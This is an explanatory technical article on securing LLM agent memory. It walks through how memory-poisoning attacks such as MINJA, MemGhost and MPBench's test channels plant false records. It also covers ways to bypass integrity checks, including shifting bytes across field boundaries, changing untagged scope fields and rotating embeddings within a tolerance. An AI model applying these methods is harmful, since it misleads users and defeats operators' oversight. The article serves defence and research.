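# Integrity Checks, Write Auditing and the Separation of User and System Memory in LLM Agents

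## How agent memory is stored, used and altered

A large language model (LLM) retains nothing from one conversation to the next. An LLM agent is a language model that ordinary software, called the harness, runs in a loop so that the model can call tools, for example to search the web, send an email or pay an invoice. The harness carries out these tool calls. Many agents now also have persistent memory, which is text that the harness saves in one session and shows to the model again in a later one. Each saved item, called a record, consists of text and metadata (who wrote it, when, and from what source). Records are kept in a memory store, which can be a database or a folder of text files.

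Memory lets an assistant get better at a job over months, but an attacker who can alter the saved text can steer what the agent does in later sessions the attacker never sees. Three kinds of control address this risk. Integrity checks detect when someone has altered, deleted or restored a record. Write logs show who saved what, and from which source. Separation keeps one user's memory apart from the memory that governs the agent for everyone.

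### What an agent remembers

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) divides long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, including preferences. Experience memory holds past tasks and their outcomes. Procedural memory holds steps that the agent loads and follows when a matching task comes up, and a harmful change there tends to do more damage because the steps directly control what the agent does. Summaries can add to any of the three types. When a conversation outgrows the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the harness has the model compress the history, and part of the result may go into the store.

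Many agents also read instruction files, which contain standing orders in plain text. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, keeps its instructions in AGENTS.md and what it has learned about its user in MEMORY.md. It loads the core files at the start of every session, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026).

Suppose a company runs a purchasing assistant with two users, Ana and Ben, and its store holds four records.

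| Record | Text | Writer | Origin | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Payments above $10,000 need a second approver. | Operator | Operator's configuration | System |
| R2 | Group my invoices by project. | Ana | User input | Ana |
| R3 | Northgate Paper takes payment at account 4471. | Agent | Supplier's web page | Ana |
| R4 | Deliver my orders to the Leeds warehouse. | Ben | User input | Ben |

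The writer is a principal, an identified party that can write records: a user, the agent, a tool, or the operator who runs the service. The origin is the channel through which the content first arrived. In R3 the writer and the origin differ because the agent wrote a summary of content from a web page. R1 is system-scoped and governs the agent for all users. R2 and R4 are user-scoped and should affect only their owner's sessions. R3 is in Ana's scope because the agent saved it while working for her.

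### One record from web page to payment

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and forget and roll back. R3 goes through the first four roughly as follows.

1. Ana asks how to pay Northgate. The model's output contains a call to the browser tool, the harness fetches the page, and a program strips out the markup and hands the model plain text. That text can include words that the page hides from human readers.
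2. The model's next output asks to save a one-line summary. The harness writes R3 to the store with its metadata. Dash and colleagues note that agents typically have no validation step at this point.
3. The harness indexes the record, often by computing an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. Later housekeeping may merge, compress or delete the record.
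4. Three weeks on, Ana asks the assistant to pay an invoice. The harness computes an embedding of her request and fetches the few closest records. (Some harnesses skip the search and load a whole file.)
5. The harness pastes the text of R3 into the prompt, next to the system rules, the tool descriptions and Ana's request.
6. The model outputs a payment call with account 4471 in it, and the harness executes the call. A payment is a sensitive action, a tool call with real consequences.

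Dash and colleagues represent a memory system as a triple (S, W, R), where S is the store, W maps the current context to an update of S, and R maps a query to a subset of the stored entries. In the systems they describe, R returns entries without checking where they came from.

The gap between steps 2 and 4 causes much of the trouble. By the time the money moves, the web page may have changed or disappeared, and a filter that checks only the current conversation will find only Ana's request to pay an invoice. The two remaining phases extend the problem. Another user's session may retrieve R3 from a shared store, and deleting R3 may leave its content in summaries that the agent made from it.

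### Why stored text can act as an instruction

An LLM takes in its whole prompt as a single sequence of tokens (word fragments). That sequence includes the operator's rules, the user's request, the web page and the retrieved memories, and no separate channel marks which parts are commands and which are data. Conventional software usually keeps the two apart, so text in a "bank account" field is not run as a command unless the programmer has made a mistake. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) traces the weakness to work from 2023 on indirect prompt injection, in which text from outside makes a model follow instructions its user never gave. Dash and colleagues add a second weakness, which is that the model cannot reliably tell which source a sentence came from once a prompt mixes several.

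Memory makes this worse partly because of where it is placed. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its persistent memory into the system prompt, where operators put their own rules. Text from a stranger's web page can then appear beside the company's policy. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Idan Habler, an AI security researcher at Cisco, called memory "a persistent retrieval and instruction layer". People used to ordinary databases tend to miss the instruction role. Lin and colleagues report experiments in which a sufficiently prominent retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instruction and determined which tools the agent called, in what order and with what arguments.

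Even a perfect separation of commands from data would not solve the whole problem. R3 contains no command, but if the account number is wrong, the agent pays the wrong party while following Ana's instructions exactly.

### Three unwanted changes

An out-of-band change alters the store without passing through the harness. For example, if a contractor with the database password edits R1 so that the limit reads $100,000, the harness has no record of the edit, and the next session loads the new limit as company policy. Early attack research assumed this kind of access. Lin and colleagues cite AgentPoison (2024), an attack that succeeded at least 80% of the time with under 0.1% of the stored entries poisoned. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) also assumes an attacker who can repeatedly write forged entries into the store without controlling the agent.

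Critics find that assumption too generous to the attacker, and they may be right about a locked-down database, but the objection is weaker for hosted memory. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* (2026) describes a lab test in which researchers at the security company Darktrace compromised a developer's machine, took its Claude credentials, and used a memory store on Anthropic's platform to pass jobs to a coding agent. A standard API key gave access to memory stores, but OAuth credentials (login tokens that an application obtains on a user's behalf) did not. The researchers created their own store instead of rewriting someone's existing records, so the test shows only that a stolen key gives direct access to this kind of storage.

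A poisoned write is a harmful record that arrives through the normal, permitted route. For example, a criminal could put up a copy of Northgate's site with a different account number. The agent would summarise the page faithfully, and the harness would save R3 as usual. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a similar proof of concept built by the security firm Forcepoint. A page posing as an emergency travel advisory carried hidden text, which a travel assistant stored as a useful fact. The assistant later recommended the attacker's fake provider. Forcepoint also lists fake vendors and fake approval chains among the things an attacker could plant. Fake vendors would affect R3, and fake approval chains would affect R1.

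A wrong-scope write may contain sound content. Ben's note about the Leeds warehouse (R4) is accurate and he was entitled to save it, but if the harness files it under system memory, Ana's orders go to Leeds as well. Conversely, if R1 were filed under Ana's name, the second-approver rule would no longer apply to Ben. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) describes a research group whose agent writes one member's crystallography methods into a shared playbook and then, when a colleague asks what the group is doing, reveals her unpublished direction. Attackers can also try to widen a record's scope deliberately. Habler's team at Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, a since-fixed method for compromising the memory of Anthropic's Claude Code, and he describes how a single poisoned item could spread across sessions, users and subagents. Giving a record wider scope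 or more authority than it had when written is called promotion, and scope rules exist mainly to control it.

### Changes that nobody intended

Ordinary bugs produce the same symptoms. A harness that mixes up two session identifiers will save Ana's preference under Ben's name, and a careless restore from backup can bring back last year's payment limit.

Consolidation, in which a model rewrites accumulated records into shorter, more general ones, is common in memory systems and can damage memories in a less obvious way. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that the usefulness of consolidated memories first rises, then falls, and can end up below that of having no memory. Even with memories consolidated from correct solutions, GPT-5.4 failed 54% of a group of problems from ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, that it had previously solved without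 memory. Agents that could choose whether to keep, delete or consolidate records mostly kept the raw ones, and they got twice the accuracy of agents whose harness forced consolidation.

Consolidation can also change how certain a record sounds. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) compares two shipped memory products, mem0 and LangMem, with a control that stores each conversation turn word for word. The products turned hedged remarks into flat assertions, and the agent followed the confident wording regardless of who had made the remark. In the purchasing example, "the page lists 4471, though it may be out of date" becomes "Northgate takes payment at account 4471". When such a rewrite also hides that the content came from an untrusted source, researchers call it laundering.

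### Integrity, provenance and authority

In the narrow sense, a memory record has integrity if it is unchanged since the harness saved it. Software can check this with a hash, which is a short value computed from the record, or a keyed tag, which is computed from the record and a secret key. Lin and colleagues use the word more broadly. They also require summarising and merging to preserve the information and authority that a later decision relies on, so an authorised summariser breaks integrity if it turns a tentative claim into an apparent fact. The narrow sense is more useful for judging mechanisms because no hash can detect wording that was already overconfident when the record was saved.

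A record's provenance is where it came from: the principal that wrote it, the origin of its content, and its lineage (the chain of earlier records and sources behind it). Its authority is which decisions it may determine. R1 has the authority to hold up a payment, but R3 should have no authority to approve one. At most, R3 provides an account number for someone to check.

A record can therefore be unaltered and still false. When R3 contains the criminal's account number, every byte is still as the harness saved it, and the provenance correctly shows that the agent wrote it on a known date from a known address. An integrity check will pass the record every time it runs before Ana pays the invoice. A reviewer can at least see from the provenance that the number came from a web page and not from anyone at the company.

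### How often attacks succeed

In June 2026 Dash and colleagues published MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases for poisoned writes. It rests on four channels through which text enters long-term memory:

- Outside text orders the write outright, and the agent stores what the text dictates.
- The system prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving relevant information, and the model judges whether new content fits it.
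- The harness compresses the conversation when the context window fills up or the session ends, and the summary goes into memory.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure.

Each test case plants one adversarial text in material that the agent handles during an ordinary task, such as an email, a file or a web page. After the session, a second model checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. If it does, the agent gets a related question in a new session, and the test is whether its answer or action reflects the planted record. The table gives percentages, and those for "used" are out of the planted records that reached the store.

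| Attack | Channel | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: used | HERMES: written | HERMES: used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open command to remember something | Outright order | 18.25 | 44.23 | 42.67 | 86.33 |
| Command that waits for the user to say "yes" or similar | Outright order | 67.89 | 13.79 | 76.00 | 92.76 |
| Claim repeated until the summary keeps it | Compression | 45.10 | 11.31 | 85.17 | 69.86 |
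| Plausible false fact | Standing policy | 8.33 | 5.93 | 64.50 | 42.12 |
| Fake record of a past success | Standing policy | 31.67 | 11.72 | 73.33 | 35.45 |
| Task designed to become a harmful procedure | Finished task | not applicable | not applicable | 58.33 | 61.67 |
| Average | | 34.25 | 17.40 | 66.67 | 64.70 |

Across both agents, 50.46% of attempts got a record written, and 41.05% of those records affected a later session. Dash and colleagues call the first figure the attack success rate, but an attacker gains nothing from a record that the agent never uses. The share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal is the write rate multiplied by the rate at which written records affect a later session. Calculated class by class, it is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES.

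Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap must come from the harnesses and their prompts. HERMES writes to memory more readily, compresses its memory at a threshold of only 2,200 characters, and loads what it has saved into every new session. In these tests, OpenClaw fetched a memory only when the model called a search tool. The same habits that make an agent good at long jobs also make it easy to poison. Filters for prompt injection helped only in part. The best of the four that Dash and colleagues tried caught 67.67% of the attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, and it did much worse on plausible false facts than on overt commands.

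The study's limits include its use of a single model and the way it delivered hostile text. For email, Slack and web browsing, the testers pasted the text into the prompt with a label marking it as untrusted outside data, whereas a real deployment would deliver it through a tool call.

MINJA, an earlier attack, gave much higher numbers. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined whether an ordinary user with no access to the store could poison it only by asking questions. Suppose an attacker wants a medical agent to return patient B's data whenever someone asks about patient A. He asks a normal question about A and adds a remark that A's data is now saved under B. The agent follows the remark in its reasoning and stores the exchange as a worked example. The attacker then repeats the question, shortening the remark each time,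 and the agent keeps producing the false link because it now retrieves its own earlier examples. Eventually the store holds an innocent-looking question about A together with reasoning that leads to B, and the agent retrieves this record the next time someone asks a genuine question about A.

The attacker's queries produced the false reasoning 98.2% of the time on average, and more than 95% of the time on every dataset. Victims' later questions triggered it 76.8% of the time, with averages ranging from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% on a simulated web shop.

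The test conditions favoured the attacker. All users shared one memory bank, which began with four harmless records or none, and two of the three agents stored every exchange without judging its quality. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also criticises the earlier work for its idealised settings, citing the small starting memory, limited attack queries and fixed retrieval parameters. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100, attack success on the dataset with the 57.0% result fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, but it stayed above 80% on the other two datasets in that test. A fuller memory therefore gives some protection, but not dependably. The attack would work on the purchasing assistant only if Ben's sessions wrote to memory that Ana's sessions read, which is a good argument for keeping the two apart, though Dong and colleagues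 reply that an attacker can hijack an account.

Two attacks from July 2026 avoid the shared store by working through content that the agent reads. MemGhost is a tool that writes a single email to make the agent save a false note without mentioning it in its reply. In one test case, the note claimed that the user's daily limit for Zelle transfers had risen to $10,000. The Hacker News reports that the full attack, from the saved note to the changed answer in a later session, worked in 87.5% of background runs against OpenClaw on GPT-5.4 and 71.4% against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit on Sonnet 4.6. The OpenClaw rate is far above the 5% from MPBench for the same agent. MemGhost targets the core files that OpenClaw loads every time and uses a model trained specifically to write the emails, but the underlying model also differs between the two tests, so it is unclear how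 much each factor contributes. The MemGhost tests also began with the email already in an inbox that the agent reads, so they did not test whether it would get past a spam filter.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes the other attack, GhostWriter, which plants memories through untrusted tool inputs. Digital Trends' *Hidden prompts can secretly rewrite an AI’s memory* reports rates of roughly 98% for injection and around 60% for later activation. Such rates depend heavily on which cases are counted. Lin and colleagues cite an attack, InjecMEM, that succeeded 76.6% of the time once the agent had retrieved the planted record, but 35.6% of the time when the attack also had to get the record retrieved.

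### Use by real attackers

The best evidence of memory manipulation outside laboratories comes from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant a recommendation in an assistant's memory. Most were in "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, and Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that anyone can add to a website. The figures include attempts that may not have worked. Microsoft found that the effect varied by assistant and over time, and in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier by others.

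Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a criminal case that surfaced in October 2026. The company Forever Security found a hostile AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The file was disguised as routine engineering guidelines and was meant to get OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious software package, but Forever's product stopped the attempt. Nobody knows how the file arrived, but a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without a click, which would be an out-of-band change to an instruction file. In Forever's own tests, most of which used a harmless stand-in for the package, Codex ran the attacker's program in more than 90% of attempts.

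Beyond that, few attacks are on record. Darktrace has not seen attackers use its memory-store technique. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning broadly and that most known cases are researchers' demonstrations. That is probably right as of November 2026, but the lack of sightings is weaker evidence than it would be for ransomware, whose victims receive a ransom demand. Few users open their agent's memory files, and an agent that runs in the background often sends no message. Tim Bazalgette of Darktrace told Help Net Security that a company's exposure depends in part on whether it can see writes to the store.

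## Detecting an altered record with hashes, keyed tags and signatures

After an out-of-band change, the record in the store differs from the one the harness saved. The harness can detect this by computing a short value from each record when saving it, then recomputing the value before using the record and comparing the two. The procedure has five steps.

1. The developer fixes an encoding, which is a rule that turns a record into exactly one sequence of bytes.
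2. The developer chooses which fields go into those bytes, for example the text, the writer and the scope.
3. When the harness saves a record, it computes the value from the bytes and stores it.
4. When the harness reads the record back, it rebuilds the bytes and computes the value again.
5. If the two values differ, or the stored value is missing, the harness keeps the record out of the prompt. It can drop the record or quarantine it, which means setting it aside for a person to inspect.

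Ordinary code should handle the hashes, tags and signatures. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes a design in which a program outside the model checks each record before its text enters the context window. If the model did the checking, it would have to read any forged text first, and that text could include a claim that the check had already passed.

### Who can forge each kind of value

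SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any sequence of bytes into a 256-bit value. Nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output, and changing one character of the input changes about half of the output bits. The function uses no secret, so anyone can compute the correct hash for any text.

HMAC mixes in a secret key K. With H standing for SHA-256 and ‖ for joining two sequences of bytes, the keyed tag of a message m is

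HMAC_K(m) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m))

where K is padded to a standard length, opad and ipad are fixed constants, and ⊕ combines two sequences bit by bit. The second pass through H closes a loophole in the simpler formula H(K ‖ m). Someone who saw that value could compute the right value for certain longer messages beginning with m without ever learning K.

Ed25519 is a signature scheme with two keys. The private key produces a 64-byte signature, and the public key only checks signatures.

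| Value | Needed to create it | Needed to check it | Who can forge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256 hash | Nothing secret | Nothing secret | Anyone |
| HMAC tag | Secret key | The same secret key | Anyone who holds the key, including every program that only checks tags |
| Ed25519 signature | Private key | Public key | Only a holder of the private key |

A keyed tag is enough when one harness does all the writing and reading, as in the purchasing assistant. If the company wants an outside auditor to check the records, a signature is better because the auditor can verify them without being able to forge them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes a signed format for memory entries partly so that readers don't have to trust the storage system. Signatures still fail if an attacker can replace the public key that the reader uses.

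The protection also depends on where the key is stored. The documentation of *acrf memory guard*, a small signing library, warns developers not to put the key in source code or next to the memory data. Its example reads the key from an environment variable, which is common practice but a poor fit for some agents. An agent that can run shell commands under the same account may be able to print that variable, so one successful prompt injection could reveal the key. It is safer to run the tagging code as a separate service that the agent's tools cannot reach.

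### R1 with a raised limit

The harness might encode the operator's payment rule, R1, like this:

`{"id":"R1","origin":"operator-config","scope":"system","text":"Payments above $10,000 need a second approver.","writer":"operator"}`

The contractor with the database password inserts one zero, so that the limit reads $100,000. What happens next depends on what the harness stored.

If the harness stores a plain SHA-256 hash in the next column of the same table, the contractor can compute the hash of the new text and overwrite the old one. At the next session, the harness recomputes the hash, finds a match and loads the higher limit. A plain hash stored there catches disk errors and careless edits, but not changes by someone who can rewrite both columns. It would detect the contractor's change if the harness kept it somewhere the contractor cannot write.

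If the harness stored an HMAC tag, the contractor has three options. He can leave the old tag, which no longer matches the record. He can guess a new one, with a 1 in 2^256 chance per guess. Or he can delete the tag and hope the harness treats the record as one from before the company introduced tags. Deleting the tag works surprisingly well against software upgraded in stages, so step 5 rejects a missing value as well as a wrong one, which engineers call fail-closed behaviour.

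Dropping R1 is unsafe, however, because an assistant that never sees the rule has no reason to ask for a second approver. The contractor could therefore get what he wants by damaging the record on purpose. When a record that limits what the agent may do has a mismatch, the safe response is to block payments until the operator has restored the rule. R2 can be dropped safely, because the worst outcome is that Ana's invoices arrive ungrouped.

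### Turning a record into bytes

The same record can be written in many ways. JSON, the text format in the example above, allows fields in any order, extra spaces, and the number 1 written as 1.0. Databases and programming libraries make such changes without warning, and any of these changes alters the hash. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the responses of LLM services, avoids this problem by converting every object to a canonical form before signing. It uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), a public standard that fixes the order of fields and the format of numbers. *AEX* also forbids signing objects that have no single canonical form, including those in which the same field name occurs twice. If a field is duplicated, the program that checks a record and the program that uses it could read different copies.

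The signed bytes must exclude the signature itself. In *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording which human authorised an agent's actions, the program builds the object without a signature field, converts it to canonical JSON, signs the resulting bytes and then attaches the signature.

An encoding can be too strict or too loose. agconf's *File Integrity Checking*, the manual of a tool that manages agent instruction files, describes a typical false alarm in which an unchanged text fails its check because Windows and Unix mark the end of a line with different bytes. The opposite error is more dangerous because it goes unnoticed. Before version 2026.2.15, OpenClaw sorted simple lists before hashing its sandbox configuration, according to *CVE-2026-27007 Detail* in NVD, the US government's database of software vulnerabilities. The order of some of those lists mattered, so two different configurations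 could get the same hash, and OpenClaw could keep using an old container when it should have built a new one. This fault didn't involve memory, but a harness that sorted a list of approvers before hashing it would make the same mistake if the first person listed had to approve first.

Field boundaries are another weak point. Suppose a harness joins the text, the session number and the time without any separator, and saves R3 in session 2093 without a full stop at the end. The bytes then contain

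`...takes payment at account 44712093...`

Someone with access to the database can move the first digit of the session number to the end of the text. The account becomes 44712 and the session becomes 093, but the joined bytes are identical, so the old tag still matches. The attacker has little choice of account number, but any change that passes the check is a failure. Writing the length of each variable field in front of it, or giving fields a fixed width, prevents this. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) puts a length before the company's name and gives every other field a fixed width. It also stores weights as whole thousandths so that different programming languages cannot round them differently.

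AEX and Saidi's system also put a fixed label in front of the data that identifies its type. Without such labels, if a harness used the same key for memory records and log entries, an attacker might be able to present a valid log entry as a memory record.

### Fields that the tag leaves out

A check protects only the fields that go into it. Suppose the harness computes the tag of R4, Ben's delivery note, from the text, the session and the time. The contractor changes only the scope field, from "Ben" to "system". The harness recomputes the tag from the same three fields, gets the same result and admits the record, so Ana's next order goes to Leeds. If the scope had been part of the input, the tag would not have matched.

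The simplest rule is to sign every field. *MemLineage* (2026) signs each entry with Ed25519, and the signature covers the writer, the trust level, the list of parent records and every other field except the signature itself. Saidi's signatures cover the company and the memory's identifier, so a signature valid for one company's record fails on another's.

Some records have no scope field because their scope depends on where they are stored. A file in Ben's folder belongs to Ben, and moving it to the shared folder changes its scope without changing its content. For such records, the harness should include the storage path in the input when it computes the tag. At read time, it should check the tag using the path where it found the record.

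Some fields, such as a counter of how many times the agent has used a record, change too often for this. Leaving them out is reasonable only if they don't affect what the agent does. A weight that decides how high a record ranks in search does affect it, because an attacker who sets R1's weight close to zero removes the rule from most sessions without changing its text.

### Vectors and search indexes

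A harness that finds records by similarity depends on their embeddings, which people rarely look at. If the contractor leaves R1's text alone but replaces its embedding with that of a sentence about office plants, a search for payment rules will no longer find R1. The text would still pass any check, but the harness might never check it because the search didn't return R1. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) reviewed the major vector databases and found no sign that they verify the provenance of stored embeddings by default.

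When the harness computes its own embeddings, it can include their values in the data it tags, so that any later change to them makes verification fail. Many vector databases compress embeddings and return only an approximation, so the harness must tag the compressed form or keep the original elsewhere. The search index may also hold its own copy of the embeddings, which checking the record does not verify. Rebuilding the index from verified records at intervals would limit the damage from an altered copy.

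Detection is harder when somebody else supplies the embeddings. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) studies small offline devices that receive signed packages of text with precomputed embeddings. The signature shows who published the package, but a dishonest publisher can sign harmless text together with embeddings that do not match it. A checker can recompute the embeddings and compare them, but even honest embeddings differ slightly from machine to machine, because computers round after each addition and the order of additions varies with the hardware and with how many texts the program handles at once. Exact comparison therefore usually fails, and the checker has to allow some tolerance.

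Feretzakis and Papaspyridis worked out which queries the tolerance leaves open to attack. A checker that accepts any cosine similarity of at least τ lets an attacker rotate an embedding by up to arccos τ. A query's margin is its angle to the nearest wrong record minus its angle to the right one. An attacker who rotates the wrong record towards the query can make it outrank the right one whenever the margin is smaller than arccos τ. An operator can therefore calculate the share of queries at risk from unaltered data by counting those with margins below that angle.

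Suppose Ana's question about paying Northgate is 40 degrees from R3 and 42 degrees from a note about another supplier. A tolerance of 0.999 allows a turn of about 2.6 degrees, which is enough to rank the other note above R3.

Margins were small in all five text collections tested. Even an idealised tolerance no larger than rounding error left up to 5.5% of queries exposed, or at most 1.2% with exact duplicates excluded. A tolerance wide enough to cover the difference between full-precision and low-precision versions of a small embedding model exposed 98–100% of queries. On a Raspberry Pi running a local model, an attack within that tolerance cut the share of correct answers from 75% to 39%.

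These percentages count queries for which some wrong record could come first, which is easier to achieve than promoting one particular record. In their test of a heavily compressed index of 57,638 documents, the attack put the chosen document first for 25% of targets, although the formula had put about 100% of queries at risk for that type of compression. Every altered embedding was still within the tolerance and passed the check. Their solution is to compare the compressed codes, let the checker settle borderline cases, and then overwrite the supplied codes with the checker's own. It accepted every honest embedding in their samples on three kinds of machine.

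The order of searching and checking also matters. Suppose the harness fetches the five records closest to a question and then checks their tags. An attacker who can insert untagged records could plant five that rank closest to a common question. The harness would correctly reject all five, leaving the agent with no records for that question. The harness can avoid this by checking tags before it searches, or by fetching more records until enough of them pass.

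### Legitimate edits

Checking a tag can reveal that a record has changed, but not whether the change was legitimate. When Ben moves his deliveries from Leeds to York, the harness has to confirm that the request comes from Ben, save the new text and compute a new tag. The old version of R4 still has a valid tag, so detecting whether someone has later restored it takes further measures.

The harness should also check a record before any program uses it to write a new one, just as it does for the agent. Suppose a nightly job condenses memory without this check. It reads the altered R1 and writes "second approver above $100,000" into a shorter list of payment rules, which the harness tags like any other authorised write. The forged limit now has a genuine tag, so every later check will pass it.

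Saidi's MutMem goes further and signs the change itself. Each memory has a weight between 0.1 and 3.0 that affects how often searches return it, and the weight changes as the memory proves helpful or unhelpful. For each change, the system signs a statement that identifies the company and the memory, gives the old and new weights, and links to the memory's signed history. The database accepts the change only if the signing key is still active and the old weight in the statement matches the current one. A reviewer can then tell an authorised change from a number that someone typed into the database. Correcting a memory's text creates a new version and keeps the earlier one. Saidi reports that the system passed every case in his test suite, but he wrote both the system and the suite, and he says the scheme does not help once a signing key has been stolen.

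### A test of keyed tags

The most direct test of record tagging comes from Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*. The first of his system's two components gives each record the tag

τ = HMAC_K(content ‖ session_id ‖ timestamp)

and admits to the search only records whose tag verifies. The formula has no field for the user, the scope or the embedding, and as printed it has no separators. It would therefore miss the change to R4's scope, and unless the code adds separators it would miss the shifted account digit as well.

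Sharma built a question-answering agent for a fictional company, gave it ten tagged policy records, and wrote 15 scenarios in which an attacker plants a false policy, such as a higher expense limit. An attacker without the key can insert records directly into the database but cannot modify or delete existing ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 served as the agent and judged the answers.

| Planted records | No defence | Keyword and anomaly filter | Keyed tags |
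|---|---|---|---|
| Untagged, inserted directly | 93–100% | 87–100% | 0% |
| Tagged, saved through the normal route | 93–100% | not tested | 93–100% |

The percentages are attack success rates, each from a single run of 15 scenarios, so 93% means 14 successes. The small sample hardly matters for the zero. The harness discards every untagged record before the model sees it, so the result would be zero with any model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* makes this point about its own version of the check and does not present the figure as a measurement of the model. With the tags on, the agent still answered 90% of ordinary questions correctly.

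The second row of the table matters more for deciding what to build. Tags made no difference to a false policy from a legitimate user, because it gets a tag like any other record. Sharma also ran a more realistic version in which the attacker only talked to the agent, and the agent saved the false claim itself. The record was among the search candidates in every trial, and without any defence the attack succeeded in 65.3% of 150 trials. The harness had given the record a valid tag. Sharma's second component, which takes a vote over several answers, is designed for this case.

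The experiment does not cover the contractor's edit to R1, because the keyless attacker cannot modify anything. The tag would catch that edit, since it is computed partly from the record's text, but no tag on a record can reveal that someone has deleted the record.

Sharma also claims to prove that no filter that looks only at a record's content can guarantee that it stops every attack, because an attacker can always find fluent text that passes. The claim is too broad, since a filter that rejects everything lets nothing through, but his results support the practical point. His keyword and anomaly filter stopped at most one scenario in 15, and none when the attacker wrote with the filter in mind.

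*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) strengthens the objection to signatures. An attacker who takes over a plugin with write permission can produce entries with valid signatures, and the paper reports that a signature-based defence failed against this attack. The objection is right, but it is a reason to add other controls while keeping the tags, because a company that dropped them could no longer detect the contractor's edit. False text can also reach the model without passing through memory, for example in a faked tool result, and a check on memory records cannot detect it.

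One partial answer is to restrict which records can be signed. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) uses separate Ed25519 keys for different kinds of source, such as explicit user statements and verified tool results. It offers no way to sign the model's own prose or text from an untrusted tool, so R3, the agent's summary of a web page, would stay unsigned. If the harness also dropped all unsigned records, the criminal's account number could not reappear in a later session, but the assistant would have to look up every supplier's details again each time.

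### AWS and OWASP

According to AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls*, its hosted memory service, AgentCore Memory, keeps an append-only history that marks outdated records invalid instead of deleting them. This history does not show whether someone has silently modified a record outside the normal process. For sensitive records, AWS advises customers to generate an HMAC (a keyed tag) with its Key Management Service (KMS), store it beside the record, recompute it on every read before the content can influence a decision, and treat a mismatch as evidence of alteration.

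Keeping the tag beside the record is safe here because the key is stored elsewhere. Verification on reads catches only changes that bypass the harness, though AWS says it "catches poisoning attempts". The customer has to build the check, and the AWS guidance doesn't specify which fields the tag should cover or how to tag the records that AgentCore's own consolidation process produces.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities, publishes *Agent Memory Guard*, an open-source Python library that sits between an agent and its memory store and screens each read and write. To check integrity, it keeps SHA-256 hashes, called baselines, of entries that should never change, such as a user's identifier. Other detectors look for signs of prompt injection, leaked passwords, unusual size and rapid rewriting. The operator specifies in a policy file whether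 the library should allow, redact, quarantine or block a flagged entry.

The sources disagree about which entries the tool hashes. The project's page and Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* limit the hashes to entries designated as immutable. Gudur, who wrote the tool, says in *Your AI Agent Has a Memory Problem* that every entry gets a hash when the agent saves it. On the narrower reading, the hashes would protect R1 if the operator declared it immutable, but would not protect R2 to R4. In either case these are plain hashes, so they are only as safe as the place where the library keeps them.

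Gudur also reports that the detectors found 92.5% of more than 200 hostile test entries, but her table lists 152 entries in six categories, with an overall detection rate of about 97%. The discrepancy may have an innocent explanation, such as a later version of the test set. However, the figures are her own, and they mostly measure pattern matching on content, so they are little evidence of how well the hash check works.

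### Baselines for instruction files

Instruction files such as AGENTS.md usually sit on a user's disk without a database or signing service to protect them. Several small tools for OpenClaw check these files against a baseline. The user approves the current files, the tool stores their hashes as the baseline, and later scans report any file whose hash has changed. After an intended edit, the user approves the file again.

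This works for files that people write and rarely change, but it works badly for files that the agent updates, because normal use sets off an alarm every day. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?*, part of the documentation for HERMES, says that the agent maintains both MEMORY.md and USER.md. ClawVitals' *Agent Config Tamper Detection* excludes MEMORY.md, TOOLS.md and HEARTBEAT.md (a list of periodic tasks) from its comparison because they change often in normal use. Two other tools, *Soul Guardian* and *workspace integrity guardian*, divide the files differently.

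| File | ClawVitals | *Soul Guardian* | *workspace integrity guardian* |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md (the agent's character) | Reports changes | Restores the approved version | Asks the user |
| AGENTS.md | Reports changes | Restores the approved version | Asks the user |
| IDENTITY.md | Reports changes | Alerts | Asks the user |
| USER.md | Reports changes | Alerts | Not on the default list |
| MEMORY.md | Excluded | Alerts | Asks the user |
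| TOOLS.md, HEARTBEAT.md | Excluded | Alerts | Not on the default list |
| Notes in the memory folder | Not on the default list | Ignored | Not on the default list |

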